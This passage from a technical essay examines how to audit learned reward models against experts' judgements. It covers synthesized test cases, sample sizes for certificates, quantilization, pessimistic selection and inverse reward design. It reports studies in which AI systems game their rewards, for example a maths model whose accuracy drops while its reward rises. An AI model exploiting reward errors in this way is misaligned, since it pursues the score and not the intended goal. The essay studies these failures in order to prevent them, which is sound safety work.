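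A search with no other constraint could produce meaningless sequences. The optimizer therefore maximizes

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J(τ) measures how well trajectory τ meets the target and p(τ) is its probability under the model of the environment. The second term is a penalty on unrealistic trajectories, and λ sets its strength.

One of the tests was a navigation task on a square map with a goal near the lower left corner and a trap near the upper right. During training the agent started in the lower left, so it rarely went near the trap. In the final test it started in the upper right and had to go around the trap. ReQueST's reward model classified all unsafe positions correctly, and its agent never entered the trap. Reddy and colleagues compared it with two baselines that collected feedback only on positions an agent had visited in training. The baselines' reward models did not recognize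 any unsafe positions, and their agents entered the trap 75% of the time.

The high-reward search also exposed a bad extrapolation. The initial examples led up and to the right, towards the goal, and the reward model had learned that continuing in the same direction past the goal was even better. The search turned up positions in the far corner, the simulated user labelled them neutral, and the error disappeared.

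These results came from favorable conditions. The user was a program that labeled every situation correctly, even those that might have baffled a person. For navigation, Reddy and colleagues also set λ to zero, which removed the realism penalty, and they had designed the task so that this setting would work best. In a car-racing game, where unrealistic sequences were harder to interpret, the strictest realism setting worked best. When the navigation agent started from the same place in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the baselines, and sometimes worse. Inventing cases helps when the system will later face something its training did not include.

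*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the idea with paid contractors instead of simulated users. The agent had to collect apples in a three-dimensional arena without falling off the edge. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for a learned simulator, and one spent another ten hours rating short clips. The first 500 clips showed random behaviour. The optimizer generated 200 more by searching for behaviour with the highest and lowest predicted rewards.

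Training this agent involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training a conventional one, and all of them happened when contractors slipped while exploring. The conventional agent fell more than 900 times before it learned not to fall. However, it collected all three apples, while the safer agent averaged two.

Rahtz and colleagues then removed every recording of a fall from the simulator's data and retrained everything. The new agent was about as safe as before, probably because contractors had given low ratings to positions near the edge. The simulator did not need to show falls as long as it showed what led up to them. Rahtz and colleagues point out that some disasters, such as a robot dropping a porcelain cup onto a stone floor, have no visible lead-up. Experts would probably see warning signs in a health system that loses its doctors over twenty years, but they might not see any in one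 that works well until its software fails everywhere on the same day.

Researchers have since applied a similar search to language models. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes training a language model to write responses that one reward model scores highly while other reward models disagree. The researchers keep a response only if the models disagree about it significantly more than they do about ordinary responses. The paper also notes that the search may find responses that every model scores highly, where the models disagree only about how highly. These responses are of little use for finding bad responses, but they could be valuable in an audit with lotteries, where the size of a score affects how much risk is worth taking.

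### Outcomes from the optimized policy

Running an optimized policy is the most direct way to find the outcomes it produces. The auditor asks developers to optimize against the reward model in a simulator, or to generate plans without carrying them out. The auditor then draws outcomes at random from the results and puts them into lotteries for the experts to assess.

Drawing the held-out lotteries from a policy's own distribution removes the coverage gap for that policy, because the coverage coefficient is then 1.

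Regret also depends on good plans that the policy rejected, and these do not appear in a sample of its outcomes. The auditor can draw half the test outcomes from the trained policy and half from its best known rival. Each outcome is then at least half as likely in the test as under either policy, so both coverage coefficients are at most 2. If the root-mean-square error on this mixed test is 0.05, the regret from choosing the worse of the two policies is at most 2 × √2 × 0.05 ≈ 0.14. If the test draws equally from k policies, each coefficient is at most k. The regret bound applies only to policies included in the test.

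A random sample can also miss rare outcomes. If one of them would be a catastrophe, the auditor is better off searching for it than waiting for a random draw to include it.

The sample also goes out of date. One of the baselines that failed in the navigation task generated its questions this way, by following the policy that maximized the current reward model in the training environment. It never learned about the trap because maximizing reward didn't lead the policy there until its starting point changed. Retraining the reward model on the experts' answers can also make the sample out of date, even if the environment stays the same. The new policy may avoid the outcomes that the audit exposed and find others, so the auditor needs a new sample after each round of retraining.

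It makes sense to begin with outcomes from the trained policy and its rivals, since these are most likely to occur. Regan and Boutilier's weights can then rule out questions whose answers could not change the choice between policies. Any remaining questions should be about synthesized cases, especially if the system will operate somewhere new. The maximum utility split is most useful at the end, for measuring the utility of an outcome that the other methods have shown to be important.

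### Errors that every model shares

A search for disagreement finds nothing if all the reward models are wrong in the same way. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein et al. (2023) found that the combined scores of several reward models were harder to exploit than the scores of a single model, particularly when the models had started from separately pretrained networks. But language models still learned to exploit errors that every reward model in the group shared.

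*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result for a language model that learned to solve school mathematics problems. Its reward came from several other models' judgements of its solutions. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the combined reward kept rising, as had also happened with a single evaluator.

ReQueST's search for high predicted rewards can still find shared errors of this kind, because it does not require the models to disagree. If every model overrates a plan, the search puts it at the top and the experts can reject it. A good plan that every model underrates is harder to find. It may appear in the search for low scores, but among many plans that really are bad.

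An auditor also has the elicited standard, which an ordinary group of reward models lacks. If a reward model gives gains of 0, 100 and 1,000 scores of 0, 1 and 12, the auditor can tell without further questions that the last score conflicts with every concave function that fits the experts' answers, because it is above the limit of 8.2. A score of 5 is within the limits, so only a new question could show whether it is wrong. An attribute missing from both the standard and the reward model remains undetected.

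Some outcomes never come up because no generator proposes them. A simulator trained on past health records cannot represent an institution that does not yet exist, and a realism penalty makes the search even less likely to stray from those records. Experts can fill part of this gap by writing down the worst outcomes they can imagine before they see the system's plans. This takes little effort and does not depend on any model, but it only covers outcomes the experts can think of.

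### Mixing extreme outcomes with familiar ones

The probability of the chosen outcome in the lottery also matters. Suppose the optimized plan has a 0.5% chance of losing 500 and otherwise gains 100. The standard values the loss at −8 and the reward model scores it at −3. Both rank the plan above no change, but only the reward model ranks it above a certain gain of 96. That gain is worth about 0.97, while the plan's expected utility is about 0.96 under the standard and 0.98 under the reward model. The auditor could ask the experts to make this choice, but few people can say whether avoiding a 1-in-200 risk is worth giving up 4 units.

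A lottery with a larger chance of the loss exposes the same disagreement more clearly. Suppose the choice is between no change and a lottery with a 17% chance of losing 500 and an 83% chance of gaining 100. The lottery's expected utility is −0.53 under the standard and 0.32 under the reward model, so the two predict opposite choices. They would do so for any chance of loss between 11% and 25%.

Larger probabilities also reduce the distortion in the answers. The next table uses the illustrative probability weights from the discussion of cumulative prospect theory, under which people overweight small probabilities. In each row, an expert is indifferent between no change and a lottery that brings either a gain of 100 or a loss. The auditor calculates the utility of the loss assuming that the expert weights the outcomes by their stated probabilities.

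| Chance of the loss | Utility the auditor calculates | Expert's actual utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −99 | −20 |
| 5% | −19 | −7.3 |
| 11% | −8 | −4.4 |
| 33% | −2 | −1.9 |

A one-in-three chance gives almost the right answer. But if the only other outcomes are no change and a gain of 100, it can measure only a loss with a utility of about −2, and a loss of 500 is at least three times as bad if the utility function is concave.

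The auditor can reach it with a chain of questions like the one described earlier. The auditor first finds the loss that makes an expert indifferent between no change and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of that loss and a two-in-three chance of gaining 100. This loss has a utility of −2. The auditor then finds a larger loss such that the expert considers a one-in-three chance of it, with no change otherwise, as bad as the first loss for certain. Its utility is −6. Each further step multiplies the utility by three, to −18, −54 and −162.

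The number of steps depends on the expert's utility function. If each unit of loss lowers utility by 0.012, a loss of 500 has a utility of −6 and the auditor reaches it in two steps. Under the exponential function, the five steps are at losses of about 92, 181, 296, 423 and 556, so 500 is between the fourth and the fifth. With the same probability weights, the auditor would calculate a utility of −162 at the fifth step when the expert's actual utility was −133, an error of 22%. The direct question about a 1% chance gave a figure five times too large.

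Applying the result to a 0.5% chance relies on the independence axiom. People who make the Allais choices violate that axiom, so there may be no single number that fits both their answer about a one-in-three chance and their attitude to a 0.5% chance.

Mixing familiar outcomes into a lottery can also hide an expert's failure to judge the unfamiliar ones. In a lottery with a one-in-three chance of national dependence on automated care and a two-in-three chance of gaining 100, an expert may concentrate on the gain because it is the part they understand. An auditor can check for this by changing only the unfamiliar outcome. If the expert gives the same answer whether the care software fails once a year or once a week, they are probably not judging that outcome.

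Changing the odds makes the arithmetic easier and the stakes clearer, but the expert knows no more about the outcome. An expert offered a one-in-three chance of living without any ordinary clinics still has to judge something nobody has experienced.

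## What can the audit certify, and what should happen to outcomes it cannot reach?

No choice of questions will let the experts judge every outcome, so an auditor should certify a policy only for the outcomes they have judged. The strength of that certificate depends on how many lotteries the experts judged, how the auditor scored them and whether developers had already seen them. For the remaining outcomes, developers can limit how far the policy goes or ask the experts more questions while it runs.

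### How many lotteries are enough

Suppose a reward model disagrees with the experts on a fraction d of all lotteries of a given kind. If the auditor draws n of these lotteries at random, the chance of seeing no disagreement is (1 − d)ⁿ, which is below 5% once d is above about 3/n (the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3). So if the model and the experts agree on all of 300 random lotteries, the auditor can be 95% confident that the disagreement rate is at most 1%. One disagreement among the 300 raises this limit to 1.6%, and three raise it to 2.6%.

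Experts' mistakes make a perfect record unlikely even for a perfect reward model. If experts give the wrong answer 5% of the time, such a model will disagree with them on about 15 of the 300 lotteries. Taking the majority of five independent answers to each lottery reduces this to about one disagreement in every three tests of 300 lotteries. But it takes 1,500 answers, for example from 30 experts answering 50 questions each, and it does not remove mistakes that most experts share.

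The limit also applies only to the kind of lottery the auditor drew. Suppose 285 of the 300 lotteries concern gains between 0 and 100, the other 15 concern large losses, and all 300 agree. The overall limit is 1%, but the limit for large losses, based on 15 lotteries, is 18%. An auditor should therefore divide the lotteries into groups with similar outcomes (strata) and report each group separately.

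This requires many lotteries. With five strata and 95% confidence in each limit, the chance that at least one limit is wrong could be as high as 25%. To be 95% confident in all five at once, the auditor needs 99% confidence in each, which takes about 460 agreeing lotteries per stratum for a limit of 1%, or about 2,300 in total.

### Weighting by lost value

A disagreement rate gives trivial and disastrous mistakes the same weight. For each disagreement, the auditor can instead calculate how much utility someone would lose by taking the option the reward model prefers, then average these losses over all the lotteries in the stratum. If 30 of 300 lotteries produce disagreements with a loss of 0.002 each, the average loss is 0.0002. If only one lottery produces a disagreement, but with a loss of 6, the average is 0.02, which is 100 times as large.

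If there are no disagreements across n lotteries, the average loss is at most 3/n times the largest loss that a wrong choice could cause. If utilities range from −10 to 1, the largest loss is 11, so 300 agreeing lotteries limit the average loss to 0.11. Without a lower bound on utility, no number of agreeing lotteries can limit the average loss.

### Why a test wears out

Suppose developers submit 20 reward models, each of which disagrees with the experts on 6% of a stratum, and the auditor tests them all on the same 60 lotteries. Each model has a 2.4% chance of agreeing on all 60 and being falsely certified as disagreeing on at most 5% of the stratum. If the models' disagreements are unrelated, there is a 39% chance that at least one is falsely certified.

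The auditor can correct for repeated attempts by agreeing on a maximum number in advance. For 20 attempts, doubling the test to 120 lotteries is enough, provided the auditor reveals only whether each model passed and stops at the first pass. Between attempts, developers then learn only that the last one failed. If they see which lotteries a model failed, they can train the next one to get exactly those right, so those lotteries are no longer held out and the auditor needs new ones.

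If the policy is retrained but the reward model stays the same, the old answers are still valid, but the new policy may make the lotteries with undetected disagreements more common. If no lottery in a stratum becomes more than three times as likely as it was in the test, a 1% limit on disagreement becomes 3%. If the new policy produces outcomes that the old one never did, no such multiple exists, and only a new test can supply a limit.

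### Three verdicts and a sample certificate

Before the test, the auditor should choose the largest average loss that would be acceptable. Each stratum then gets one of three verdicts:

- Agrees: the upper limit on the average loss is below the chosen tolerance.
- Disagrees: the lower limit is above it.
- Not assessable: the experts' answers do not support either verdict.

An auditor who gives the third verdict should say why, because the remedy depends on the reason. Asking more questions will help if there were too few answers, but probably not if the answers changed with the wording of the questions.

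A certificate for the public-health planner might look like this, with invented results:

> This certificate applies to budget planner 3, trained on reward model 7, for one annual national health budget.
>
> Each question compared a lottery over this policy's simulated outcomes with a lottery over those of its closest rival. Each pair belongs to the stratum of its least familiar outcome. All limits hold jointly with 95% confidence. The tolerance is an average loss of 0.05.
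>
> | Outcomes | Share of the policy's outcomes | Lottery pairs | Disagreements | Average loss | Verdict |
> |---|---|---|---|---|---|
> | Gains of 0 to 100, familiar programmes | 62% | 460 | 0 | at most 0.01 | agrees |
> | Gains of 100 to 1,000, familiar programmes | 25% | 460 | 0 | at most 0.03 | agrees |
> | Losses of up to 50 from closing clinics | 8% | 460 | 69 | at least 0.09 | disagrees |
> | Larger losses | 0.5% | 15 | 0 | at most 2.9 | not assessable (too few answers) |
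> | Any outcome that depends on nationwide automated care | 4.5% | none usable | unknown | unknown | not assessable (answers changed with the wording) |
>
> This certificate covers gains of 0 to 1,000 from familiar programmes. It does not approve plans that risk any other outcome. It expires if developers retrain the planner, change the reward model or let the planner propose new kinds of plan.

The two strata with the verdict "agrees" contain 87% of the policy's outcomes, but we can infer little from that figure about whether the policy is good overall. A 0.5% chance of a loss worth −10 lowers a plan's expected utility by 0.05. If the loss is worth −1,000, the same chance lowers it by 5, more than the best certified outcome could add.

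Developers could forbid any plan that risks an outcome the certificate doesn't cover. The restricted planner would be a different policy and would need its own test. It might also be able to propose very few plans, since most ambitious plans carry some risk of a large loss. The alternatives below allow some risk of uncertified outcomes.

### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer as a way to limit harm without having to put a value on it. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution of actions that people trust, such as the plans human officials would draw up. It ranks the actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. No action can then be more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times what it was under that distribution. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research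 Institute, where Taylor worked, says that no other strategy with the same limit on expected harm does better.

Suppose one official plan in 100,000 would lead to a loss of 500. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks such a plan at most once in 1,000 decisions on average. The expected harm per decision is then at most 0.01 if the loss is valued at −10, and at most 1 if it is valued at −1,000. The auditor can know that the risk is at most 100 times what officials already accept without knowing which value is right. This makes the method attractive for outcomes that experts cannot judge.

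The choice of q matters a great deal. In the earlier example, 0.1% of plans are worthless but get the top score, and the reward model scores the rest correctly, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| Fraction q | Chance of a worthless plan | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (copy the officials) | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.94 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 0.002 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0 |

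For comparison, choosing the best of 1,000 candidates gives a worthless plan 63% of the time.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined an assumption behind the guarantee. Carey divides the true value of an action into the explicit reward, which the system can see, and an implicit reward, which it cannot. If the average implicit reward under the base distribution is at least −k, and no action's implicit reward is above c, a quantilizer can lose at most

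k/q + c(1 − q)/q

from implicit rewards. With k = 0.001, q = 0.01 and c = 0, the limit is 0.1. With c = 0.01 it is 1.09. Small hidden benefits can make this much difference because they may offset hidden harms in the officials' plans, and a quantilizer may keep the harms while discarding the benefits. If hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only copying the base distribution has any guarantee.

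Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated environments, using recordings of people performing each task. In one, a hopping robot received its explicit reward for leaning forward, although the real aim was to move forward and stay up. In all three, a system trained to maximize the explicit reward scored highly on it but did badly at the real task, where the quantilizers did better. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat simple imitation of all the recordings in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

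One of those two was a pinball game, the only environment with a theoretical guarantee. Its data came from 380 recorded games, so the top 1% was fewer than four games, which is very little to learn from. These results support quantilization as a replacement for unlimited optimization, but they are weak evidence that it improves on imitation.

MIRI also warns in its announcement that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. With q = 0.1, any one year's budget is at most ten times as likely as under the officials' distribution, but a particular sequence of ten budgets could be ten billion times as likely. If each year's harm adds to the last, the total expected harm is still at most ten times as large. But if the harm comes from the combination, as when ten ordinary-looking budgets gradually leave a country dependent on automated care, the yearly limit offers almost no protection. The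 planner would then have to quantilize whole ten-year programmes.

### Pessimistic selection

Huang and colleagues designed a selection rule, InferenceTimePessimism, that gives up some score to avoid depending on outcomes where the reward model may be wrong. In the limit of many candidates, it maximizes

average score − β(C − 1)/2,

where C is the coverage coefficient relative to the base policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. The solution never picks candidates below a cut-off score. Above the cut-off, it makes each candidate more likely in proportion to how far its score exceeds the cut-off. Unlike a quantilizer, it therefore prefers the highest-scoring candidates among those it accepts.

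If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β = 0.02, the cut-off is 0.8 and the top candidates are ten times as likely as under the base policy. The average score is 0.93 and the coverage coefficient is 6.7. Drawing more candidates brings the system closer to these figures but not past them, whereas with best-of-N the score keeps rising.

In the earlier example where the reward model mostly overrates the top few per cent, this rule gives an average true utility of 0.87. Best-of-N peaked at about 0.85 with 12 candidates and fell to 0.36 with 1,000.

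Huang and colleagues compared best-of-N with the pessimistic rule on school mathematics, harder mathematics and a set of mathematics and chemistry questions. Their main comparison used one small language model, four reward models and up to 8,192 candidates. On school mathematics with the weakest reward model, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base model, while the pessimistic rule raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. The pessimistic rule did better in eight of the 12 combinations of task and reward model, and was behind by less than one percentage point in the other four.

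Many of these differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured the pessimistic rule, because the researchers reported its results for the best β but did not tune the number of candidates for best-of-N. The experiments are good evidence that the rule prevents large losses from a bad reward model, but much weaker evidence that it beats best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

To choose the ideal β, an auditor would need to know the reward model's error on outcomes from the base policy and the coverage coefficient of the policy that the optimized policy should compete with. The experts can help estimate the error for large losses, where the sample certificate lacks only their answers, but not for nationwide automated care. Developers often estimate uncertainty by training several reward models, which *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*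 (2025) describes as a practical way to limit overoptimization. But this method misses errors that all the models share.

### Reading a stated reward as evidence

A reward function that works well in familiar situations may have been written without any thought for unfamiliar ones. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) presents a method based on this observation and on the assumption that designers tend to choose rewards that lead to good behaviour in the situations they had in mind. Any other reward function that would have led to equally good behaviour in those situations is then about as likely to be what the designer meant.

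In their example, a robot's designer expects only grass and dirt. The stated reward does not penalize lava, but a reward function with a large penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on every map without lava. The robot should therefore treat the value of lava as unknown. Similarly, the utility v of an outcome that appeared in none of the experts' lotteries is arbitrary.

The robot draws a sample of reward functions that fit the designer's choice, values each square of the map by the least favourable of them, and plans the best route on those values. In simple simulated maps, this cautious robot reliably avoided lava, whereas a robot that took the stated reward literally often drove through it. Both did worse when the designer's reward depended on a classifier that labelled every square as one of the known terrains. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could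 label lava as the target. The cautious robot did worse because it had to use behaviour planned on the classifier's labels to infer a reward based on raw sensor readings, which made it harder to identify what was uncertain. A planner given only life-years could make the literal robot's mistake, since its input doesn't show that a gain of 80 came from an unfamiliar kind of plan.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admitted that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava. In the planning example, the same caution would rule out both eradicating a disease and handing every clinic to an automated system. The worst-case rule also needs a reference point, much as the choice between a certain 100 and a gamble on 1,000 depended on the scale. The researchers tried several and got the best results by comparing each route with the average route from training, which may work less well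 when the new situation is very different from training.

Later researchers mostly tried to reduce the uncertainty by asking designers for more information. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets designers write a separate reward for each situation, then combines these rewards as evidence about a single true reward. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), designers instead choose among candidate reward functions. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) has the system propose new situations where the current reward might fail, so the designer can revise it before deployment. In a simplified driving task, this improved the car's behaviour in held-out situations more quickly. He and Dragan caution that the method works best when the situations available during development include everything the system will meet later.

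### Asking while the system runs

Developers don't have to foresee everything if they keep asking questions after deployment. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, describes a system that collects the situations it meets into batches. For each batch, a person picks the candidate reward function that gives the best behaviour in each situation, and the system updates its reward estimate and carries it over to the next batch. It plans cautiously wherever the reward is uncertain. Liampas reports that the system adapted quickly to new features, but tested it only on a 12-by-12 grid.

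The main advantage of waiting is that experts need to judge far fewer outcomes. In Marklund and colleagues' example with a million groups of outcomes, a designer who could wait to learn which group was attainable would need only about 2.33 bits of information instead of 2.33 million. Their bound of millions of bits applies to a reward function fixed in advance, so it does not rule out asking experts as the system learns what it can reach.

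One could let the health planner aim, in each annual budget, for gains up to 1.5 times the largest the experts have already assessed. The limit would rise from 100 to 150, then to 225, and would pass 1,000 after six rounds. At 460 lotteries per round, this would take 2,760 lotteries and, more importantly, six years, which would delay any plan that could have gained 1,000 in the first year.

This procedure has no guarantee like the quantilizer's. It works if experts can judge each new outcome, if someone notices that the outcome is coming within reach, and if there is still time to stop. A larger vaccination programme probably meets all three conditions. A country's dependence on automated care may not, because closing the last medical school could make it permanent in a single step. A trial in a few districts would help, as long as the developers keep enough doctors elsewhere to reverse it.

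### The value given up

One objection to all four approaches is that they hold the system back from unusual outcomes in general, including the unusually good ones that people optimize to find. Suppose one official plan in 10,000 would gain 1,000 by eradicating a disease, and the experts value that gain at 3.0. An optimizer that recognized the plan would certainly choose it. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would choose it at most 1% of the time, so the plan would contribute at most 0.03 to expected utility. The pessimistic rule in the example above would choose it at most 0.1% of the time. The cautious robot's method would avoid it while its value remained uncertain, and asking during deployment would delay it.

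*Quantilizers and Generative Models* goes further and argues that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base model to exactly the extent that it is more powerful. That seems too strong. In the example with worthless plans, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 raised average utility from 0.50 to 0.94, while the chance of a worthless plan rose only from 0.1% to 1%. Limited optimization can achieve a lot when many ordinary plans are better than the average one. The objection is much stronger when nearly all the value lies in a few extraordinary plans, since a system cannot favour those without also making equally rare disasters more likely.

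*When to use quantilization*, a post by Carey, justifies the method by arguing that people may forget to mention a possible failure but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. Even so, quantilization can multiply the chance of a disaster by up to 1/q, so disasters must be rare in the base distribution. To keep the chance of a disastrous plan below 1% with q = 0.01, disasters must make up less than one in 10,000 of the officials' plans. By the 3/n rule, an auditor would need about 30,000 randomly chosen plans without a single disaster to be 95% confident of this. Few governments have that many comparable plans on record, and the recent ones are too new to reveal harms that take twenty years to appear.
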